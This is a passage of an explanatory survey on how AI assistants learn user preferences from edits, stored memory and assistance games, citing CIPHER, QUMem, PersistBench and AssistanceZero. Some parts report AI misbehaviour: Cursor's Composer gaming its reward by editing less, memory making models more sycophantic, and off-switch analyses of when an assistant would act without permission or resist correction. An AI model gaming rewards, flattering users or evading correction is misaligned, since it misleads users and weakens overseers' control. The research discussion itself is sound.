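| One general preference, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same examples, with a preference inferred each time | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, using five similar tasks | 32,974 | 10,058 |
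| The true preference, given in advance | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails. With a different method of comparing tasks, it reduced editing by 26% for summaries and 73% for emails. Learning a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than learning nothing, probably because a rule that suited one kind of document was wrong for the others.

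Even with CIPHER, the summaries needed five times as much editing as when the assistant knew the user's true preference. The most common fault was failing to infer the preference behind the edits. The model often missed that the user wanted short sentences, or text addressed to "you", even when the edits clearly showed it.

The email result is harder to interpret. Only about a quarter of the emails CIPHER retrieved were of the same kind as the new one, about what random selection would give with four kinds. Some of the improvement may have come from preferences that suited several kinds of email, but if so, the method that used one general preference should have done better than it did.

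People took part only in small checks of the summaries. Seven raters compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73% of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one based on past examples. Three others edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers had given them. Neither check shows whether people's edits reveal their own preferences.

### Why the preference is in words

The alternative to CIPHER's written phrases is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the user's edits and changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. No single weight stands for "no formal closing", so the user cannot look up what the model has learned or delete one mistaken preference. With CIPHER, Ana can read the phrase "no formal closing" and change it to "no formal closing, except to clients".

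Gao and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could undo behaviour that developers had tested for safety. But a short phrase cannot record everything about a person's style, and readable phrases help people catch mistakes only if someone reads them. Nobody corrected CIPHER's phrases during the experiments.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets users see and change what the system learns. It helps people organise a series of talks by proposing plans and drafting emails to speakers. It turns users' edits and decisions into written policies, email templates and rules for when to stop and ask. In the paper's example, a speaker asks to present by video. No policy covers this, so the system asks the organiser. The organiser allows it, and the system adds a rule for future requests. Ten people tried the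 system in a two-day simulation, and the researchers also ran three real deployments. Participants became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the system more, but still wanted control over unusual cases.

### Edits that reveal no preference

PRELUDE treats every edit as a sign of preference, but people also edit to correct facts or add information. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to notes that an AI product had drafted from their conversations with patients in 30,000 real appointments. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support, such as an added laboratory result that only the clinician knew about.

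A model that learns to imitate such edits may learn to invent results. Jeong and colleagues tested this by training models on partly artificial edits to hospital discharge summaries. Models trained on all the edits wrote summaries more like those clinicians had written, but also added unsupported content. When the researchers first removed edits that were unsupported or reflected personal style, the models kept much of the improvement and added far less unsupported content.

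CIPHER partly guards against mistaking other edits for preferences by asking the model only about writing style and formatting, but it still asks the model to infer a preference after every large edit. If Ana adds two paragraphs of news that the assistant could not have known, CIPHER might record "prefers more detail". A safer system would first decide whether each change was a correction, new information or a matter of style, and store only the style changes as preferences.

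*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROSE, a method that adds another safeguard by breaking an inferred preference into parts and discarding any that the user's other writing does not support. PROSE also redrafts the text with each new description to check whether the result is closer to the user's version. It did 33% better than CIPHER on a revised set of tasks, but the users were again simulated.

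### Faults that users leave alone

An unedited sentence is weak evidence that the user likes it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until the drafts reflected their own style. The participants also wrote similar texts without help. Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' own writing, but by a computer measure of style the edited drafts still resembled AI text more than that writing. Participants still considered them as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone.

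In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited AI paragraphs until they felt the text reflected their opinion. Their edits were so few and small that the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Some people may be satisfied with a style they would not have chosen, or may not think a fault is worth fixing.

CIPHER cannot distinguish these cases from a perfect draft. When the user changes little or nothing, it stores the preference it just used as if the user had confirmed it. If Ana is too busy to fix a stiff email, the next one is more likely to be stiff too.

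One remedy is to treat an edited version as better than the draft without assuming that it is ideal. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compared treating edits as better with treating them as ideal by fine-tuning models on edits from simulated users. A thorough user fixed every fault, while a "weak" user fixed only some each time. They measured how much a thorough user would still need to change in new summaries, as a proportion of the draft's length. The proportion can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

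| Training method | Learned from a thorough user | Learned from a weak user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited version to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation helped a lot when the user had fixed everything, but hardly at all otherwise. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries. For emails, learning only from the comparison was slightly better than combining them when the user was thorough, and clearly better when the user was weak.

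### A test with real people

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both simulated and human users. The users adapted summaries for a given audience, such as children watching television. One assistant learned nothing, another saw the last five edits, and a third kept a written list of preferences.

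After a single edit, both learning methods beat the assistant that learned nothing when GPT-4o played the user. In a test with 30 people, the assistant that saw past edits did not improve significantly over the course of ten summaries. The assistant with a written list did improve, but the researchers distrust this result because everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences. They conclude that neither method provided a benefit.

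The assistant had less to learn from real people's edits than from those of simulated users, who rewrote more thoroughly and in a more consistent style. People's finished summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for the simulated users. The assistant detected that people had shortened its summaries but did not record by how much, and its later drafts were no shorter.

This doesn't show that CIPHER fails with real users. The test left out CIPHER's retrieval step, the groups had only 8 to 13 people, and participants had been told not to spend too long on each summary. The researchers also excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, for working too quickly or leaving the first summary unchanged. An assistant in real use would have to learn from such people too, so the large reduction in editing that Gao and colleagues found in simulation is probably too optimistic.

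### Starting without a history

CIPHER's first draft for a new user is generic because it has no edits to learn from. The same problem returns when an established user starts a new kind of task. If Ana has only written to colleagues, the nearest examples for a letter of condolence will be brisk notes about reports and meetings. Some preferences also take longer to learn than others. In samples from the simulation, CIPHER had recorded a preference for bullet points in Wikipedia pages by round 19, but at round 12 it had not inferred that film reviews should be in question-and-answer form.

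Gao and colleagues suggest starting with a publicly available history of other people's preferences. Like CAPE's use of other users' profiles, this may misjudge someone unusual. A person's existing writing is probably a better guide, partly because no AI draft has influenced it. DoubleAgents lets organisers upload old emails and rehearse with simulated speakers before it contacts anyone. An assistant can also ask a new user one or two questions, which are most valuable when it has no edits to learn from.

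### Learning from acceptances

Software companies already learn from users' reactions on a large scale, mostly in programming tools. They generally use these reactions to improve one model for everyone, without recording each person's preferences. A new user benefits immediately from other people's reactions, but someone with unusual habits may get suggestions that suit the majority.

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next change, which they can accept with one key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. By Horvitz's rule, with C = 0.25 and B = 0.75, a suggestion is worth showing when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting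 model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with a fifth fewer interruptions.

Acceptance can also mislead, because programmers may accept code and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on Copilot's acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code, and a new model raised this figure by 20%.

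Ignored suggestions are also useful evidence of what a user wants. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test in which preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing reduced dismissals per user by 22%, without any change to the model.

Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits became 2.3% more likely to remain in the code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. But Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

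## Stored memory in chat assistants

CIPHER learns only when a user edits a draft, whereas the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry almost anything a person mentions into later conversations on any subject. Someone who once asked for recipes without meat may, months later, get a travel plan that lists only vegetarian restaurants. That is often what they want, but the assistant has to record the preference correctly, find it at the right moment and judge whether it still applies.

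### What the assistants store

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first, launched in April 2024, kept a list of "saved memories". ChatGPT added to the list only after a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It saved nothing else, and the memories it saved went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and compiles memories without being asked. Bonifacic (2026) reported on the third version on 4 June 2026 in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. This version relies mainly on a stronger form of dreaming.

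Claude's older memory system summarised a user's chats every 24 hours and supplied the summary to every new conversation outside a project. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced a replacement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates to 25 August. Claude now saves separate topics in short files during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next chat starts with the new date.

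Google's assistant, Gemini, draws most widely on information from outside conversations. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, it can combine past chats and the user's instructions with information from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, if the user connects those services. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that Google added a page in November 2026 where users can read and correct what Gemini has gathered.

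| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sources** | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps | Chats and tasks given to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer work | Past chats, instructions and connected Google apps |
| **What the user sees** | A summary, or the older list of saved memories | A list of topics, each in its own file | A summary sorted into categories such as work and relationships |
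| **What the user can change** | Correct or delete details, or ask ChatGPT not to mention them | Edit or delete each topic | Edit or delete details and see past changes |
| **A catch when deleting** | Deleting a chat may leave a saved memory made from it | Deleting a chat leaves the memories made from it | Disconnecting an app leaves its information in past chats |

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the memory summary shown to users may leave out details the assistant can still use, so a user who finds no mistakes in the summary can't be sure that none exist. It also says the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less often but deletes nothing. Anthropic lists everything in Claude's memory by topic, which is easier to check, although Claude can also search old chats separately for paying users.

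The companies also differ over what an assistant should avoid learning. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude does not store information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns this on. It never stores some details, such as immigration status and government ID numbers. The default protects privacy but makes the assistant somewhat less useful. A user with a gluten allergy, for example, has to opt in or mention the allergy with each request for recipes.

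Much of what these systems store is their interpretation of what users said. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) discusses a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the user pastes in a long profile that another assistant had compiled from months of chats. Gaertner argues that such a profile contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". This criticism applies more to dreaming than to the saved memories of 2024, many of which began with an explicit instruction from the user.

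### From a conversation to a later answer

The companies publish few technical details, but research systems usually work in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a conversation and writes short statements about the user, such as "is vegetarian".
2. **Store.** The system saves each statement, often with its date and a link to the conversation it came from.
3. **Retrieve.** When a new request arrives, the system looks for relevant statements, usually by comparing vectors, as CIPHER does.
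4. **Add.** It places those statements in the model's input alongside the request.

As with CIPHER's phrases, the model's weights stay the same, and a user can correct a memory by rewriting it.

In *MAPLE*, Piskala (2026) argues that developers too often treat storing information, learning from it and applying it as one problem. Applying a memory has to take milliseconds because the user is waiting, while learning can run in the background for minutes or hours. In Piskala's example, an experienced engineer keeps skipping the introductions to an assistant's answers. The assistant may conclude that she finds introductions condescending, when she was just short of time that week. It has stored her behaviour correctly but learned the wrong thing from it. Piskala's system reflected 75% of users' traits in its answers, compared with 45% for an assistant with no memory. Because the baseline had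 no memory, the result doesn't show that separating the three jobs made the difference.

Extraction can also combine statements that should be stored separately. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who says in one chat that they like concise code and that their current project must work with Python 3.9. The liking for concise code is a lasting preference, while the Python version is a requirement of one project. An assistant that stores both as a single note may apply the Python 3.9 requirement to the programmer's next project.

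Xu and colleagues distinguish behavioural preferences, such as for a certain tone or way of reasoning, from topical ones, such as an interest in a subject. Behavioural preferences are often stable across tasks, while topical ones depend more on context. An assistant can therefore apply a remembered preference for short answers fairly widely, but it should require more evidence before bringing an interest in sailing into an unrelated request.

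### How often assistants follow what they know

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, a test of whether a model follows a preference the user mentioned earlier in a conversation. It contains 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, chosen so that an ordinary helpful answer would probably violate the preference. When ten turns of unrelated conversation (about 3,000 tokens) separated the two, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time if nothing prompted them to consider it.

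In these tests, the models failed to use the preference even though it was still in their input, so better storage alone would not have helped. Reminding the model to consider the user's preferences improved the results, as did further training on similar examples. The models are old now, but the distinction between having a preference available and acting on it still matters for newer systems.

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory on three abilities: recalling facts about the user, following their preferences and accounting for the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores.

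| Ability | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

All three improved greatly in a year. In both years, though, ChatGPT was better at recalling facts than at following preferences, and the 2026 version still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. A factual question may need only one remembered detail. In OpenAI's example, a photographer asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT looks up the camera and lights they mentioned earlier. Planning a trip for the same person means deciding which of their many known tastes should affect the hotel, the meals and the sights.

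### QUMem: from a remembered fact to the present request

PersonaMem, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides these abilities into finer categories. A model reads a long history of conversations with a simulated user whose preferences change over time, then picks the best of four replies to a new message, so random guessing would score 25%. Some questions test whether the model can recall a fact, and others test whether it can follow how a preference has changed or apply what it knows in an unfamiliar situation.

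Wang and colleagues designed QUMem for the harder questions. It first divides the history into episodes, using a small model that judges whether each message continues the same event or task as the one before. It then extracts three types of memory from each episode. For a user who has taken up swimming, they might be:

- **A fact:** the user joined a swimming club.
- **A preference:** the user prefers swimming classes with a supportive atmosphere.
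- **A transferable insight:** the user tends to choose exercise that puts little pressure on them.

Suppose this user moves to a town without a pool and asks how to stay fit. A system that searches for memories similar to the request will probably find the swimming club, which is no use there. A system that uses the insight can recommend a beginners' walking group over a competitive running club, although the user has never mentioned either.

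When a request arrives, most systems search once for memories that resemble it. QUMem first identifies what information about the user it needs, then writes a separate search for each item and chooses which types of memory to search. It combines the results into a short account of what the user wants now, including which preferences have changed and which apply in this context. The answering model receives this account together with the request.

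The table compares QUMem with Mem0, the strongest of three earlier memory systems overall. Both used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| PersonaMem question | Mem0 | QUMem |
|---|---|---|
| Recall facts the user shared | 76.6% | 83.3% |
| Recognise the latest preference | 74.4% | 77.1% |
| Recall why a preference changed | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Follow the full history of a preference | 59.6% | 69.4% |
| Make a recommendation that fits | 65.8% | 75.7% |
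| Apply what it knows to a new situation | 55.9% | 71.3% |
| Suggest new ideas | 38.9% | 46.2% |
| All questions | 63.3% | 70.6% |

QUMem gained 7 points on recalling facts and 15 on applying them to new situations. The gap between those two abilities was 21 points with Mem0 and 12 with QUMem. Much of the weakness in earlier systems was therefore in the reasoning between finding a memory and using it. Tests that removed parts of QUMem support this. With the less capable GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.5% without the stage that interprets the request and combines the evidence, but only to 58.4% without the division into episodes.

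Raising the number of memories returned by each search from three to five improved accuracy from 59.1% to 61.0%, but raising it to ten gave 60.8%, perhaps because the extra memories were mostly irrelevant. Long histories remained difficult for GPT-4o-mini with QUMem, which answered 66.4% of questions correctly when the history was about 32,000 tokens long and 56.2% when it was about a million.

Choosing the best of four replies is also much easier than carrying out tasks for someone. On KnowU-Bench, where an agent must complete phone tasks in line with the user's past behaviour, QUMem succeeded 17.4% of the time and Mem0 12.8%. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model would probably do better, but QUMem answered most PersonaMem questions correctly with the same model.

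Despite its extra structure, QUMem used about 1,200 tokens per message to create memories, compared with 6,400 for Mem0. QUMem makes exactly three calls to a large model per episode, whereas Mem0 checks every extracted item separately. These figures exclude the small model that divides up the history and the three extra steps QUMem takes when a request arrives, while the user is waiting.

### When memories go out of date

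OpenAI illustrates stale memory with a user who asked for dinner recommendations in Singapore and then flew home to California. When the user asks for a takeaway that is still open, ChatGPT lists restaurants in Singapore. OpenAI's new memory system is supposed to rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

A memory's age alone doesn't show whether it has expired. A nut allergy mentioned two years ago probably still matters, while a request for "somewhere near my hotel" may be useless by the next morning. To deal with the same problem in Lumière, experts chose how quickly each kind of evidence should lose weight. A chat assistant handles too many kinds of information for experts to do this by hand, so a language model has to estimate how long each kind is likely to stay relevant.

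*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use history when acting for a user. Its 161 service tasks, such as making bookings and placing orders, each depend on earlier sessions. The histories include changes of mind, contradictions and matters left unfinished. A language model played the user. To pass, an agent had to leave the database in the correct state, give a satisfactory reply and use the right tools in the right order. Each agent attempted every task three times.

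| Model | Passed at least once in three attempts | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 75.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 67.7% | 32.9% |

The last column is more relevant because a user who hands over a booking needs it to work every time. No agent reached 50% on this measure. Most failures involved a missing step, usually a check. For instance, agents often did not look up the user's current membership status or benefits. Merin and colleagues conclude that the agents treated information from old sessions as current.

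This explanation is an inference from which tools the agents left out, so it is less certain than the scores. The scoring is strict, because an agent can fail for skipping a check even if the booking turns out right. But a membership that was active in March may have lapsed by June, and one lookup would show whether it had without troubling the user. An assistant should check such a memory before relying on it, especially before spending the user's money.

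### Preferences applied where they do not belong

A memory can be accurate and current but irrelevant to the request. *OP-Bench* (2026) calls inappropriate use of memories over-personalisation and divides it into irrelevant use, repetition, and agreeing with the user because of what the assistant remembers about them. Adding memory made these faults common across several models and memory systems. The models tended to retrieve memories and give them too much attention even when the request didn't call for them.

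*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models for two of these problems. In one set of tests, the model had memories from one part of the user's life and a request about another. The median model failed 53% of the time by bringing in something inappropriate. The results show that models are poor at ignoring irrelevant memories they have been given, but the tests were built to expose this fault and don't measure how often it happens in everyday use.

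Models in PrefEval had the opposite problem: they ignored a preference that should have changed the answer. Fixing one problem can easily worsen the other. For example, telling a model to pay more attention to the user's preferences will probably improve its restaurant recommendations, but also make it mention the user's hobbies more often when they are irrelevant.

*OP-Bench* tried a more selective fix called Self-ReCheck, which filters retrieved memories for relevance before the model answers. It reduced over-personalisation while largely keeping the benefits of memory. Horvitz's reasoning about when to act and when to wait suggests that the filter's strictness should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Wrongly leaving out a user's nut allergy could be dangerous, while mentioning it unnecessarily only adds a sentence. The filter should therefore let the allergy through even when it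 is unlikely to matter, but require much stronger evidence of relevance for a fondness for football metaphors.

Commercial assistants leave some of this filtering to the user. Claude can keep a project's memory separate from everything else, and users can turn memory off for a single chat before it starts. ChatGPT lets users mark some of the sources behind a reply as irrelevant. According to a Google help page, Gemini users can regenerate a response without personalisation. This option lets them see what their history changed, but they will use it only if they already suspect a problem.

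### When memory makes an assistant more agreeable

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it tells users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Memory could make this worse, since an assistant that remembers a user's opinions has more opinions it can agree with.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that context. They looked for two kinds of sycophancy. In the first, the model too readily approves of what the user has done. In the second, its explanations adopt the user's point of view, for example on politics.

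Context often increased the first kind, and short memory profiles of the user had the largest effect, raising it by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added text was an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so knowledge of the person can't be the whole cause. The second kind increased only when the model could correctly infer the user's views from the conversations. Improving a memory system's ability to infer users' beliefs may therefore also make the assistant more likely to echo them.

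*PersistBench* found a median failure rate of 97% in its tests of sycophancy caused by memory, again using cases chosen to provoke it. OpenAI discussed ordinary use in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

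Assistants can't solve this by ignoring the user's views altogether, because some requests depend on them. To help the writer with the half-finished section defend its argument, for example, the assistant needs to know what the writer believes. That belief should not influence the verdict when the writer asks whether the argument is sound, although a memory of how much statistics the writer knows could still shape the explanation. A filter could separate memories that would change the content of a judgement from those that would change only its presentation. Users can test for the problem by asking the same question in a chat without memory and comparing the verdicts.

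### Habits, impulses and considered wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) raises an objection that would apply even to an assistant that extracted every pattern correctly and never applied one in the wrong place. Online platforms infer what people want from what they do, but people often act on impulse or out of habit, in ways they would not endorse on reflection. A record of their behaviour mixes these choices with ones they would endorse. A platform with the best intentions and unlimited engagement data could therefore still make its users worse off.

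Their model gives each user two decision-makers. One is impulsive and carries on if the last item was tempting enough. The other considers whether continuing is worth the time, but gets to decide only when the impulse is absent. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each item in a feed takes time worth 2 to the user:

| | Value of each item | Chance that impulse carries the user on | Average items before a considered choice | Net benefit |
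|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 3 | 50% | 2 | +2 |
| Feed B | 1 | 90% | 10 | −10 |

Feed B holds the user's attention five times as long and leaves them worse off. A system trained only on viewing time would infer that they preferred it. More data would increase its confidence in this mistake, because it assumes that people choose what they want. The standard formula for inferring utilities from choices has a similar weakness, because it treats departures from what people want as random noise, and impulses are not random.

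Chat assistants can also mistake what a user repeatedly asks for with what the user wants. Someone learning Spanish might keep asking for full translations when tired in the evenings. An assistant might store "prefers complete translations" and start offering them unasked. That memory would predict the person's next request very well, but the unasked translations would make it harder for them to learn Spanish. PersonaMem and similar benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because they score an assistant against a preference written into a simulated user's profile, and that user has no impulses they would rather resist.

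The best reply is that a conversation contains much better evidence than viewing time. The learner can say, "I'm trying to learn, so correct my Spanish instead of translating." People also explain their reasons to chatbots and object to answers, and they can rewrite entries on the memory page. These acts are usually more deliberate than watching one more video. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, some changes that raise engagement also make users happier, but engagement data alone cannot distinguish these from the harmful ones.

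This reply is strong when users have stated their wishes, but weaker when a background process compiles memories from whatever they typed. ChatGPT's move from saved memories to dreaming made its memory more complete and current, but also increased the share of inferred material. Even a stated wish isn't always decisive. The learner may have an urgent letter from a Spanish landlord and want a translation tonight. An assistant that insisted on a lesson would be putting an old resolution ahead of a reasonable present goal. The assistant could instead store the stated aim and the observed habit separately, each with its source, and, when they conflict, ask the user which should apply.

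## AssistanceZero: treating the user's goal as a hidden reward

A chat assistant's memory may hold two notes about a traveller, "likes short journeys" and "careful with money". The notes don't show which matters more when the fastest flight is also the most expensive. To weigh the two preferences, the assistant needs utilities, which it can estimate from the traveller's choices. AssistanceZero, a system from 2025, builds on this idea. It learns to help a person by treating their goal as a hidden score that both it and the person are trying to raise.

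### Inferring utilities from a choice

Suppose the traveller picks flight A (fast and expensive) over flight B (slow and cheap). The assistant considers two explanations and gives each a prior of 0.5. The utilities here are invented.

| What matters to the traveller | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Price | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The last column uses the standard formula for noisy choices, with the rationality parameter β set to 1. If time matters, for example, the chance of choosing A is exp(2) ÷ [exp(2) + exp(0)], or 0.88. By Bayes' rule, the probability that time matters is 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

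If β is 0.1, people choose much more randomly. The chances of picking A become 0.550 and 0.475, and the probability that time matters rises only to about 0.54. The assistant would need about eight such choices to become as confident as it was after one in the earlier case. At β = 10, a single choice raises the probability above 0.9999, so one accidental click would make the assistant almost certain. The traveller made the same choice in all three cases, so the different results come only from the assumption about how people choose.

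Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends this inference from single choices to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers specify a numerical reward for each step, which plays the role of utility, and a program learns to maximise the total. IRL instead uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with building an assistant this way. A robot that adopted its owner's reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself in the morning. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximise the owner's reward, so that it tries to get coffee for the owner. The harder problem is that IRL assumes people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were learning from them, but a robot learns very little from watching someone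 make coffee efficiently. The person could teach it more by explaining the steps and showing where the spare coffee is, and the robot could learn more by asking what the buttons do.

### A reward that both share and only the user knows

An assistance game allows for this teaching and asking. The user and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the user knows the goal, θ, that determines it. The reward at step t is R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the current situation, a is the user's action and b is the assistant's. The assistant starts with a prior over θ and tries to maximise the expected total reward, averaged over the goals the user might have. A discount factor can make later rewards count for less.

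In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied an early version in which the user has one of a fixed set of goals. Their desktop assistant predicted which folder a user was heading for and offered shortcuts. It compared favourably with a program that other researchers had hand-coded for the same job. It started with a model of new users as "close to rational", then adjusted to the individual. Fern and colleagues also proved that finding the best way to assist is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method can solve every such problem, so practical systems have to approximate.

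Fern and colleagues treated the user as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the user a second player, who can choose to teach. In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies, and θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are very slightly better:

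| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, but gains 4.1 because the robot then makes a better-informed choice. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

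A robot that assumes people never teach will misread a deliberate signal. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on robots, assistance games are distinctive in that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done with a different goal. The person and the robot also need compatible strategies, but real users have not agreed on these with their software beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a user and an assistant can learn to cooperate over repeated rounds when the assistant sees the reward it received but cannot work out what reward another action would have produced.

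### Why the assistant would accept correction

The assistant's reward depends on θ, so information about θ is valuable to it. This gives it a reason to watch before acting, and to ask when the answer is worth the user's effort, without a separate bonus for asking questions. It also gains nothing by fooling the user, whereas an assistant that learns from people's ratings can be rewarded for work that only looks good.

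Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same reasoning to correction. An assistant can act at once, do nothing, or announce its plan and let the person stop it. Suppose it is considering moving a traveller to another flight, which would be worth +10 if the change is welcome and −10 if it is not. Stopping the plan is worth 0. With these invented numbers, the expected utilities are:

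| Chance the change is welcome | Act at once | Propose it to a user who always judges correctly | Propose it to a user who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

A user who always judges correctly blocks only bad changes, so proposing a change is never worse than making it without asking. With a fallible user, an assistant that is 60% sure of a change should still propose it, but one that is 95% sure does better by going ahead without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

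The same reasoning is dangerous when the assistant's confidence is misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are only partly rational, an assistant will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, and warns against learning methods that ignore this uncertainty. An assistant in an assistance game can therefore lose its reason to accept correction if it becomes certain of their preferences. This supports making permission a separate condition, as Tang, Cao and colleagues do.

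### A building game with more than 10^400 goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set out to show that the approach could work with far more. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person and an assistant work together to build one of more than 10^400 possible houses in a space 11 blocks by 10 by 10. Only the person can see the plan, and the two cannot talk, so the assistant has only the blocks and the person's actions to go on.

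Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1. Some help, such as digging out a foundation the person has outlined, requires little knowledge of the plan, but adding decorations requires much more.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that tries out actions and makes those that lead to higher rewards more likely. PPO could easily build a house when it knew the plan, but when the plan was hidden it learned to do almost nothing. If one in 20 of an untrained assistant's blocks is right, each block earns −0.9 points on average, while standing still earns 0. The person's blocks also change the shared score, so the effect of the assistant's own actions is hard to isolate. PPO had to use this single noisy score to learn both how to guess the house and how to act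 on the guess.

The researchers got PPO to build about 7% of the house by rewarding only the assistant's own actions and adding a training signal for correct blocks. But the assistant and the person then no longer share the same reward, and the researchers warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from building to earn the points itself.

### Predicting first, then planning

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves. AlphaZero can do this because the rules of chess determine what each move leads to. In the building game, the next situation depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a plan the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict four things from the game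 so far:

- which type of block belongs at each location
- what the person will do next
- which of the assistant's own actions look promising
- how much reward to expect from this point on.

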